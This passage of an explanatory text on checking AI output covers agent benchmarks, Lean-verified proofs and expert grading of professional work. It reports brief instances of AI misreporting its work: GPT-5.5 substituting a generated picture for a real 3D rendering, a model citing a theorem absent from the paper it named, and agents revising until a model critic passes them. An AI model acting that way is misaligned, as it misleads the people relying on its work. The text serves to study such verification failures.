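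For the fourth check, a different agent handles Ana's original request on another copy of the records. This second agent's final database serves as a pseudo-oracle for checking the first agent's.

The table shows which checks would catch four possible errors.

| Error | Rule on the log | Expected end state | Reworded request | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays before confirming identity | Caught | Missed | Missed | Missed |
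| Refunds $65 for one of the two wordings | Missed | Caught if the tester uses that wording | Caught | Caught if the tester uses that wording and the second agent is right |
| Always refunds the delivery charge too | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught if the second agent reads the policy correctly |
| Does nothing | Missed | Caught | Missed | Caught if the second agent pays |

The agent that does nothing passes the reworded request because it leaves the database unchanged both times. A tester can catch it with a relation that requires the result to change. For example, if the lamp's recorded price rises from $40 to $50, the refund should rise by $10.

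### Starting again from the same records

Checks that use a reworded request or a second agent need a copy of the environment that the tester can reset between runs. Without a reset, once the shop has refunded the lamp, a correct agent will refuse a second refund, so the results will differ even if the agent made no mistake. In a live system, the test would also pay out real money.

A database is easy to copy, but an agent may also send emails, call a bank or use websites. The tester can replace these with simulations, but the results then depend on how realistic the simulations are. If the tester uses the real services, changes to them can break the tests. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of 46 tasks for the Chrome browser in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, no longer worked because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's measured success rate on those tasks by 28 percentage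 points.

Resetting the test environment must also remove anything left by earlier runs. KernelBench, which tests programs for graphics processors, left correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

### Several acceptable outcomes

An end-state check accepts different sequences of actions that lead to the same result, but many real requests have several acceptable results. Suppose a traveller asks for the cheapest flight to Denver before noon, and two flights tie at $120. An agent may book either, but a comparison with a single expected database state will reject one of them.

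The tester can list every acceptable final state of the database, which is practical when there are two flights but not when there are hundreds of combinations. The tester can instead check properties of the final state. The agent must have made exactly one booking, for the right passenger and destination, with a departure before noon and a price equal to the lowest available. All other records must be unchanged. A booking on either $120 flight passes, and an agent that does nothing fails.

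Vaghasiya and colleagues use such checks in their benchmark, Tool-Veritas. A program first checks facts such as whether the agent updated a record. A model judge then assesses only what the program can't, such as how clearly the agent wrote to the customer. The judge cannot overrule a failed check. In their tests, the verdicts agreed with experts' verdicts 95.5 per cent of the time.

The restriction on the model judge matters because judges can vary widely. In LiveMCPBench, which relies on a model judge, 23 evaluations of the same setup gave scores from 57.9 to 76.8 per cent. For Ana's refund, a program would check the amount and the card, and the judge would assess whether the agent had clearly explained why she did not get the $5 delivery charge back.

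## Mathematical proofs: what remains to be checked when a computer checks the proof

A mathematical proof covers every case of its theorem, whereas the tests for a software patch cover only the inputs somebody thought of. Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose, which only specialists can check. If they write a proof in a suitable formal language, a computer can check every step, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem they meant to prove.

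### First Proof: specialists read the prose

In *First Proof* (2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research. They had solved each one in about five pages or less, but encrypted the answers at first so that no AI system could find them online. They did not grade the attempts. A correct proof may look nothing like theirs, so an expert has to read each attempt rather than just compare it with their answer.

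The second round was a graded test. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave four AI systems ten new problems and 24 hours, with no human help. The systems produced 39 solutions. Thirty specialists met at Harvard for two days to grade them, and two or three referees read each solution without knowing which system had written it. The final verdicts were:

| Verdict | Solutions |
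|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | 5 |
| Minor revisions | 12 |
| Major revisions | 3 |
| Reject | 19 |

The referees counted an error in a solution as minor if they would trust a competent mathematician to repair it without checking the repair themselves.

If the referees spent both days reading, they spent 60 working days in total, or about a day and a half per solution. One of the systems, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, wrote its ten solutions at a cost of $117.

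The solutions often gave routine steps in detail but passed quickly over the hardest one. On a geometry problem set by Larry Guth, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro quoted a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by Guth. The paper exists but doesn't contain the theorem. On another problem, the same system claimed that a property held from every starting point, but the result it cited guarantees this only from almost every starting point. Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would struggle to pinpoint that error.

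The referees could not always tell from reading a solution whether it was correct. One solution relied on a supposed fact that they could not find in the literature. They thought it was probably true but would take substantial work to prove, and they debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers. Three of them were retracted within weeks because of a sign error, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog. None of the three came with a formal proof.

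In a third round that October, the best system solved nine of ten problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and its whole run cost $36. Proofs had become much cheaper to produce, but First Proof (2026) reports that grading them again took thirty reviewers two days.

### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people can also write definitions, theorems and proofs. Its library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can use, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

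Lean treats a statement as a type, meaning a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. For example, a proof of "A implies B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If f is such a function and a is a proof of A, then f(a) is a proof of B. To check it, a program only has to confirm that f takes proofs of A and that a is one. A long proof consists of a huge number of steps this simple.

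The program that checks the proof is called the kernel. It works the same way whether the proof came from a mathematician or a language model, just as Freivalds' test does however the matrix C was obtained. Unlike that test, the kernel checks every step and uses no randomness.

A person who relies on the result still has to trust the kernel, the axioms, the definitions and the statement of the theorem.

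**The kernel** is a small program, but it can have bugs. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes a false proof that passed both the kernel and an outdated version of a second checker because of two unrelated bugs, since fixed. Lean's developers therefore recommend running several separately written checkers, which serve as pseudo-oracles for the kernel. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that it cannot accept a proof of a false statement, provided that set theory is consistent. A compiler fault could still affect it. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the developers translated con-leche into another programming language, Rust, because the same fault is unlikely to occur in both compilers.

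The axioms a proof relies on still need to be checked. Most mathematics in Lean uses three standard axioms, one of which is a form of the axiom of choice. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (2026) notes that Lean's logic is consistent exactly when ordinary set theory, together with an added assumption about very large infinite sets, is consistent. An author can also add an axiom or mark a gap with the word "sorry", and the file will still compile. Lean has a command that lists the axioms behind a theorem, and it reveals both.

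Someone must still check that the definitions and the statement are the intended ones, because no proof checker can decide this. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns that Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement".

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it came with a four-page note but no paper. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, too much for anyone to read.

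The theorem, by contrast, takes one line. In ordinary notation, it is:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s ≠ 1 and s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of s is 1/2.

The negative even numbers are the "trivial" zeros, which the hypothesis leaves out. The condition s ≠ 1 is there because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, even at 1, where the zeta function is undefined.

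This wording is part of Mathlib, not Alpöge's own, and *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described it more than a year earlier. Loeffler and Stoll had also used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes, a known result, which is some evidence that the definitions are right.

On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof. Compiling the files was only part of the work. The announcement, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and the records in Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, describe four further checks:

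1. Volunteers wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement.
2. Sutherland compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official copies, byte for byte. An altered library could have given "zeta function" a different meaning.
3. A list of the axioms showed only the three standard ones.
4. Several checkers examined an export of the proof, a 62-gigabyte data file that cannot run any code. Lean files can run code while they compile, and malicious code could interfere with a check.

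Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran separate checks. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Rubinstein reports that all the files compiled, Lean's kernel accepted every one, and a second kernel found no errors in the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems on which the results depend. Rubinstein also explained why the formal statements match the usual ones and searched the source for hidden assumptions.

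Rubinstein and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so Claude helped check a proof it had helped find. This matters less than it would if a model had judged the proof, because the verdicts come from fixed programs that anyone can rerun. Dozens of people compiled the files and got the same export.

On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic released a version with identical theorem statements and about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. By the next day, six kernels had accepted it.

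The proof was known to be correct before people understood it. The 22 November draft of Rubinstein's guide for human readers is 265 pages long, but its central inequality still depends on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove.

### A correct proof of the wrong theorem

A small slip in a statement can make it trivially true. Suppose someone wants to formalise the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by 2. A correct version is

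∀N ∃p: p > N ∧ p is prime ∧ p + 2 is prime.

In words, however large N is, there is a twin pair beyond it. Now suppose the author writes "implies" instead of the first "and":

∀N ∃p: p > N ⇒ (p is prime ∧ p + 2 is prime).

Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so 0 is never greater than N. An implication with a false condition counts as true, so p = 0 satisfies the formula for every N. The theorem now has a one-line proof that uses no facts about primes, and every checker will correctly accept it.

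Other slips make a statement false. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in natural numbers when n is at least 3. This is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A false statement has no proof, so the mistake would come to light when nobody could prove the statement. Slips that weaken a theorem are more dangerous, because the weaker statement can still be proved.

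The classification of finite simple groups illustrates the difference. It states that every finite simple group, a basic building block of symmetry, is on a certain list. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math announced a formal proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and considers the existence of the proof the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof would fail if a faulty definition left a real group off the list, because the theorem would then be false. But it could still pass if a definition accidentally let in too many groups, which would make the theorem weaker.

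Sometimes the formal file leaves out the main result. Of 290 papers that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have misunderstood what the computer had checked.

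A formal proof can also be right when the prose proof is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, asked a GPT-6 model to translate a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The prose proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the model wrote a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean therefore verified the theorem and the new proof, but not the original argument.

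They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This result is about all possible texts, and it does not rule out an expert checking one short statement. Ambiguity caused similar trouble in the Launch Interceptor specification.

### Navier–Stokes with and without an outside force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For decades, mathematicians asked whether a smooth flow in three dimensions could "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The announced result does not cover flows with no outside force.

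Let B(u, f) mean that a flow starting from u under a force f blows up. With u and f both smooth, the two statements are:

- with a force: ∃u ∃f: B(u, f)
- without a force: ∃u: B(u, 0)

The second implies the first, because zero is a smooth force, but the converse does not follow, since the blow-up may depend on the external force. Someone who hears only that "Navier–Stokes blow-up has a Lean proof" cannot tell which theorem it proves.

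The word "smooth" is just as important, because without any restriction on f, the forced theorem would be almost trivial. An author could choose any incompressible flow that blows up and define the force as whatever makes the equations balance. A formal statement that omitted the restriction would look nearly the same as the real one.

Bastounis and colleagues found differences between OpenAI's paper and its Lean code deeper in the proof. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives of another, but the Lean version uses five, which gives a weaker bound. They do not dispute the theorem, but anyone who wants to reuse the paper's stronger lemma has to check the written proof, because the Lean code proves only the weaker version.

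### Finding, formalising and checking

Formalising a proof used to take far more work than checking it by hand. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026 Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing 13 million lines.

*Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can formalise their own papers. Formalising a proof can still take longer than finding it. In September, Tristan Buckmaster announced three results with Lean proofs but held back a fourth because its formal check had not finished (Computational Complexity, 2026).

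The mechanical check takes little effort by comparison, though it needs a large computer. When Xena's author tried to compile the Fermat proof at home, the computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent a machine with 96 processor cores. For the original Riemann proof, con-leche checked the export in 3 minutes and 15 seconds on a machine running 64 threads.

Reading the statement is now often the largest human task. For the Riemann hypothesis, this takes little time because experts had already vetted Mathlib's definitions. The statement of the classification depends on 5,600 lines of new definitions, and a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, depends on more than 10,000. If an expert reads 50 lines an hour, the definitions for the classification would take 112 hours to read, or nearly three working weeks. That is longer than Anthropic's agents took to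 formalise the whole proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

Experts can reduce this work by checking a definition once and reusing it in many theorems, but a mistake in the definition would then affect all of those theorems. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

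### Questions with no formal version

Lean can check an answer only if someone can state exactly what would make it correct. Some research mathematics does not meet this condition. One First Proof problem was to find a "combinatorial interpretation" of certain numbers, meaning a natural collection of objects that the numbers count. Three systems gave different answers, all mathematically correct. Lean could confirm that each answer gives the right numbers, but the referees also judged how natural the objects were, and found some of them contrived.

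Lean also doesn't check whether a proof is clear or credits its sources, so a formal proof can pass even if it uses another mathematician's idea without attribution. In the third round of First Proof, referees found adequate citations in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions.

For claims about the world, a formal proof can establish only that a conclusion follows from its premises. Suppose a model calculates that a child weighing 20 kilograms needs 300 milligrams of a medicine, at 15 milligrams per kilogram. Lean can prove that 20 × 15 = 300, but someone still has to check the dose per kilogram against the medical evidence and weigh the child.

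## Professional work: when checking costs as much as doing

Most professional work has no formal specification that a program could check it against. A report or a set of drawings can follow every instruction and still be unusable, so an expert has to review it. If the review takes long enough, doing the work without AI would have been quicker. Two large evaluations from October 2025 measured how well AI systems do such work and recorded how long experts took to judge it.

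### GDPval: experts compare unlabelled work

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine major sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a professional's finished work, called the deliverable. In one task, described in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to turn a price list into a quote that meets certain World Health Organization standards.

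Experts graded the work on 220 of the tasks. They saw the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables from their own occupation, then ranked the deliverables. The comparison was not perfectly blind, because models have recognisable styles and the output of xAI's Grok sometimes included its name. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6 per cent of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74 per cent.

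Professionals estimated that the tasks took them 404 minutes on average. A review took 109 minutes, or 27 per cent as long. Both figures are rough. Another table in the paper gives an average of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, with a median of 5 hours. The reviewers also had a professional's version for comparison, which someone delegating a real task does not have. Reading a second version takes time, but a good one makes it easier to see what the other lacks.

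When experts compared a model's work with a human's, agreement between two experts averaged 71 per cent. Patwardhan and colleagues scored a verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and ½ for a tie. They measured agreement as 1 minus the absolute difference between two verdicts. The 71 per cent figure is modest, because a grader who called every comparison a tie would score at least 50 per cent.

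Other experts then re-rated work by GPT-5 that had lost to a professional's. In about 23 per cent of their ratings, they judged GPT-5's work to be better. In about 29 per cent they judged it bad or catastrophic, and in most of the rest acceptable but weaker. Roughly 3 per cent of the failures were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud.

### The Remote Labor Index: why people grade by hand

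*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses projects that freelancers had already completed for clients. The 240 projects include 3D models, animations, architectural plans, music and data analysis. They took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5 hours.

Grading this work by program was not feasible, because a grader has to open dozens of kinds of file, turn a 3D model round or play a game. Mazeika and colleagues also tried detailed scoring lists for each project. These often failed to capture whether the project was complete, because a design could satisfy the list and still fall below professional standards. They therefore had people judge each deliverable as a whole:

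1. The evaluator reads the client's brief and examines the freelancer's deliverable, which sets the standard.
2. The evaluator opens the AI's files and compares them, stopping early at any flaw that makes the work unusable.
3. The evaluator decides whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.
4. Three evaluators do this separately, and the majority decides.

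Each evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, less than 1 per cent of the time the freelancers had needed. This average mostly reflects how long it takes to reject bad work, such as AI videos that lasted 8 seconds when the client had asked for 8 minutes. Accepting good work takes longer because the evaluator has to check all of it before concluding that nothing is wrong. Mazeika and colleagues expect review times to rise as the AI work improves.

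The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for GDPval, but chance alone could produce such high agreement. The best agent passed only 2.5 per cent of projects, and two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5 per cent would agree 95 per cent of the time. The audits are better evidence that the evaluations were reliable. The researchers rechecked every acceptance, and two of them re-examined 50 randomly chosen projects and found no wrongly rejected work.

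Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the best score has since risen from 2.5 per cent in October 2025 to 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The same table lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3 per cent and GPT-6 Astra at 20.8 per cent. Some of the increase may come from giving agents more time, software and feedback. The first agents had about an hour for each project. By July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8 per cent, agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A second agent also criticised each piece of work so that the first could revise it.

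### Cheaper checks: programs and scoring rubrics

Some faults in professional work can be found without an expert. In the original Remote Labor Index results, 17.6 per cent of the AI deliverables had corrupted files, and a program can detect many of those. Agents can also apply such property checks to their own work. Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to convert its files to images and inspect them before submitting. This eliminated the black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs and cut the share of PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors from 86 to 64 per cent.

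A scoring rubric is a list of things that good work should contain. An expert writes it in advance, a person or a model marks each item as met or not, and the score is the share of items met. APEX-Agents, a benchmark from the company Mercor, uses rubrics for tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and a language model does the marking. Brand and Burnham consider this reasonable because the items are fairly objective facts. The best score was 30 per cent in February 2026, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* now lists 75.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5, though on a revised version of the test.

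A rubric measures only what its author thought to include. AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, reports both a rubric score and an Elo rating based on comparing deliverables in pairs. Fable 5.2 has the best rubric score and Opus 5.5 the best Elo rating. Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon score 61.2 and 61.8 per cent on the rubric, but their Elo ratings are 1,800 and 1,611. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Opus 5.5's work would win about three in four comparisons against Gemini 4 Carbon's.

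A high rubric score also doesn't mean that any single piece of work is usable. The research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks that its staff do, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models scored 65 per cent on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. A model that meets two thirds of the rubric items on every task may never produce a report that the employer would accept.

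### Model judges, and errors they share with the author

A model judge can compare whole deliverables, as the experts do. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval, based on GPT-5, reads the request and two deliverables and picks the better one. It agreed with experts 66 per cent of the time, 5 percentage points below the rate at which experts agreed with each other.

The 5-point gap probably understates the difference in accuracy, because the experts' verdicts are unreliable. If one deliverable really is better, nobody declares a tie, and the experts and the grader all err independently, the agreement formula from the Launch Interceptor section implies that each expert is right about 82 per cent of the time and the grader about 74 per cent.

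The grader also agreed less with experts when grading work by OpenAI's own more capable models, which fits earlier findings that models favour their own answers.

The Center for AI Safety built a judge for the Remote Labor Index and found a larger problem. The judge is an agent that opens the AI's deliverable and the human professional's, then decides whether a client would accept the AI's. The Center adjusted the judge's threshold on four earlier models until the judge accepted about as much of their work as people had, roughly 3 per cent. It then applied the judge to two newer models.

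| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the judge | Share of the judge's acceptances that people rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | at least 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | at least 56% |

The last column follows from the other two. Even if the judge accepted everything that people accepted, people must have rejected the rest of what it accepted. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so it can help someone choose a model but not decide whether to use a particular deliverable.

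An AI judge can share a weakness with the AI whose work it checks. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model of a bathroom and produce a realistic picture of it. It built a crude model and made an attractive picture with an image generator instead of rendering the model. A person who opens the 3D file can see that the two don't match. Agents are weak at operating 3D software, so an AI judge may have the same trouble as the author and look only at the picture.

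Shared weaknesses of this kind raise the rate of missed errors. Suppose 41 of 100 deliverables are good and the judge accepts all of them. If it also accepts 20 per cent of the 59 bad ones, about 12 of the 53 it accepts are bad. If shared errors raise that rate to 60 per cent, about 35 of the 76 it accepts are bad. Someone who sees only the judge's verdicts could mistake the increase in acceptances for an improvement.

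The newer agents revised their work until a model critic accepted it, which may add to this problem. The revisions remove the faults the critic can detect, so the remaining faults are more likely to be ones a similar judge also misses.

### When delegating pays

Let H be the hours a task takes by hand, g the hours spent generating the AI's output, v the verification cost in hours, and p the chance that the output is good enough to use. Suppose first that the check is perfect, and that the person discards every bad output and does the task by hand. The person always spends g + v, and with probability 1 − p spends H as well. The expected cost is

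g + v + (1 − p)H.

Doing the task by hand costs H. Delegating is cheaper if g + v + (1 − p)H < H, which simplifies to

pH > g + v.

The hours of work that good outputs save must exceed the hours spent generating and checking all outputs, good and bad.

Suppose a report takes 7 hours to write by hand and 1.5 hours to check, and g is close to zero. If p = 0.41, the expected time is 1.5 + 0.59 × 7 = 5.63 hours, which saves 1.37 hours. If p = 0.21, it is 1.5 + 0.79 × 7 = 7.03 hours, slightly more than writing the report by hand. The break-even value of p is 1.5/7, or about 21 per cent. The times are close to those in GDPval, and the two values of p are close to the Remote Labor Index scores of Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. Because the times and the scores come from different kinds of work, the example does not measure how much time either model would save.

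If checking takes as long as doing the task, so that v = H, the condition becomes pH > g + H. This would require p to be greater than 1, so delegating never saves time, even if the model is always right. The covenant memo in the section on legal research comes fairly close to this case. Its checks took 276 minutes and the manual work would have taken 360, so a model would have to write a usable memo more than 77 per cent of the time for delegating to save time.

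Patwardhan and colleagues applied the same formula to GDPval, counting an output as good only if the expert preferred it to the professional's. The table shows each method's estimated speed as a multiple of a professional's, so a figure below 1 means delegating loses time.

| Model | Output preferred to the professional's | Ignoring review | One attempt, then by hand | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
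| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-5 works 90 times as fast as a professional, but review and rework reduce the gain in speed to 12 per cent. This estimate is too pessimistic in some respects, because it counts ties as failures and assumes that a worker starts again after a weak output, when the worker could often repair it.

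The last column assumes that the worker keeps asking for new outputs until one is good. That takes 1/p attempts on average, for an average total of (g + v)/p, which is less than H under the same condition as before. But the calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. If GPT-5 could always do 39 per cent of the tasks and never the others, a second attempt at a failed task would fail too and add another 109 minutes of review. The real chance of success on a retry is probably somewhere in between, since a worker can also improve the request after seeing what went wrong.

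Screening reports with a program that runs quickly can make delegation save time when it otherwise would not. In the example with p = 0.21, suppose the program rejects 30 per cent of the bad reports before anyone reads them. About 24 per cent of all reports then need no review, so the average review time falls from 1.5 hours to 1.14 and the total time from 7.03 hours to 6.67.

But generation isn't always nearly free. The Center for AI Safety allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5, and freelancers had done half of the projects in the index for $200 or less.

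### When the check misses errors

Real checks miss errors. Let m be the share of bad outputs that the check passes, and L the average loss from using one, measured in hours. A bad output that the check catches costs H to redo, and one that it misses costs L. The expected cost becomes

g + v + (1 − p)[(1 − m)H + mL].

This formula still assumes no false alarms. If the check rejects a share f of good outputs, the worker redoes those too, which adds pfH.

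Accepting everything unchecked means v = 0 and m = 1, which gives g + (1 − p)L. Subtracting the cost with a check from this shows that the check is worth its time when

(1 − p)(1 − m)(L − H) > v.

The left side is the chance that the check catches a bad output, multiplied by what catching it saves. If L is smaller than H, no check is worthwhile, because redoing the work costs more than accepting the error.

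The table compares four policies for the 7-hour report, with p = 0.41 and g near zero. The review times and missed-error rates are invented. A spot check here means reading a few parts of every report. The last four columns give the expected time in hours.

| Policy | Review time | Errors missed | L = 2 | L = 10 | L = 20 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept unchecked | none | 100% | 1.2 | 5.9 | 11.8 | 59.0 |
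| Spot check | 15 minutes | 60% | 2.6 | 5.4 | 9.0 | 37.3 |
| Full check | 1.5 hours | 10% | 5.3 | 5.8 | 6.4 | 11.1 |
| Do it by hand | none | none | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

The policy that takes the least time overall depends on L, the number of hours lost to an error. Accepting unchecked work is best when L is below about 8, a spot check from 8 to 11, a full check from 11 to 30, and working by hand above 30. The last row assumes that people make no mistakes, which makes working by hand look better than it is.

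Checking by risk means checking riskier tasks more thoroughly. Suppose a company delegates 100 such reports, and an error would lose it 2 hours in each of 80 reports and 20 hours in each of the other 20. Counting time lost to errors, fully checking all 100 takes about 555 hours, checking none takes 330, and checking only the 20 risky ones takes 222. This works only if the company can tell which reports are risky before anyone has read them.

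Another kind of spot check is to read a random sample of reports in full and accept the rest unread. The average cost lies between the cost of checking everything and the cost of checking nothing, so one of those options is always at least as cheap. The sample is useful because it shows how often the model fails. If a reviewer reads 30 reports and finds no errors, the error rate is probably below 10 per cent, since at a 10 per cent error rate the chance of finding none would be only about 0.04 (0.9³⁰).

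Rare disasters can account for most of L, the average loss from a missed error. If 97 of 100 missed errors lose 5 hours each and the other 3 lose 1,000 hours each, the average is about 35 hours, and 30 of those come from the three disasters. Someone who has seen only a few dozen errors may not have seen a disaster, and would then estimate L at 5 hours and stop checking. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time and money saved leave out losses from catastrophic mistakes.

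As models improve, reviewers spend more hours reading for each error they catch. At p = 0.41, the full check takes 1.5/(0.59 × 0.9), or 2.8 hours, per error caught. At p = 0.95, it takes 33 hours. That is a good reason to check ordinary reports less. When an error could waste hundreds of hours, the full check is still worth doing, even though it will usually find nothing.

### How much easier is checking than doing?

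The ratio of v to H varies widely between tasks. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei uses "asymmetry of verification" for cases where v is much smaller than H. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and seconds to check. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as computing it, since the obvious check is to add them again. Sometimes checking is harder than doing. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and establishing whether a new diet is good for people would take years.

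Wei points out that preparation, such as writing an answer key or a set of test cases, can make checking faster. If the preparation takes F hours and reduces each review from v to v′ hours, it saves time overall once the number of outputs N satisfies N(v − v′) > F. For example, 20 hours of preparation that cut each review from 1.5 hours to 15 minutes are recovered after 16 outputs. Few one-off reports justify that much preparation, but a monthly one might.

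He concludes from this asymmetry that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and he calls this the "verifier's law". The most suitable tasks are those where everyone can agree which solutions are good, and where checks take seconds, can be run in large numbers, track quality closely and rank solutions by degree. GDPval's tasks don't fit this description well, because checking takes experts nearly two hours and they often disagree. Yet scores on both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have risen fast. These results don't refute the law, since training on tasks that are easy to check may have taught skills that carry over to the others, but being hard to check has not protected this kind of work from automation.

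A more basic objection is that people underestimate v because they overlook what a quick check misses. In one of Wei's examples, a website like Instagram takes engineers years to write, but any layperson can quickly verify that it works. The layperson can see that the pages load, but finding out whether the site leaks passwords or loses photographs takes far longer. The quick check has a small v but a large m. Similarly, a project's maintainers sometimes reject software patches that have passed their tests.

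AI safety researchers have a similar dispute about whether people could check the work of very capable systems. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* presents its author's best guess that the researcher Paul Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, and that this belief explains most of the disagreement between the two.

In an extreme case from computer science, anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no method can determine, for every program, whether it stops. A customer can avoid that problem by rejecting any program whose behaviour is unclear and asking for another. A manager can likewise refuse any financial report whose figures do not link to their sources. This lowers p, because some correct reports will be refused, but it also lowers v and m.

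### Review time in a workplace

Unlike experts who are paid to read everything in an evaluation, employees have other work to do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) studies a company that uses agents unusually heavily. By August 2026, interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half the working week to read everything their agents wrote.

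That figure is an estimate of reading time, not of actual review time. Checking takes longer than reading because a reviewer also has to open sources and redo calculations. Anthropic makes the agents, so its staff probably delegate more than most. Wilmers and colleagues found that employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents' work.

Employees still produced more code, sales and contracts after adopting the agents. A completed sale is some evidence of useful work, because a customer agreed to it. Counts of contracts or lines of code include those with undetected errors, so they can rise even while L grows.

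Brand and Burnham expect workers generally to spend more of their time checking. When there is more output than anyone can read, it makes sense to start where an hour of review saves most, which is where

(1 − p)(1 − m)(L − H) / v

is largest. Suppose a check with m = 0.1 could go either to a financial model or to an internal summary. The financial model has p = 0.8, H = 7, L = 50 and v = 1.5, so each hour of review saves 0.2 × 0.9 × 43 / 1.5, or about 5.2 hours. The summary has p = 0.6, H = 2, L = 3 and v = 0.25, so each hour saves 1.4. The reviewer should check the financial model first, although the summary is twice as likely to be bad.

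A team can estimate p from a sample and v with a clock. To estimate m, it can plant known errors in some reports and count how many the reviewers catch, although planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones a model makes.
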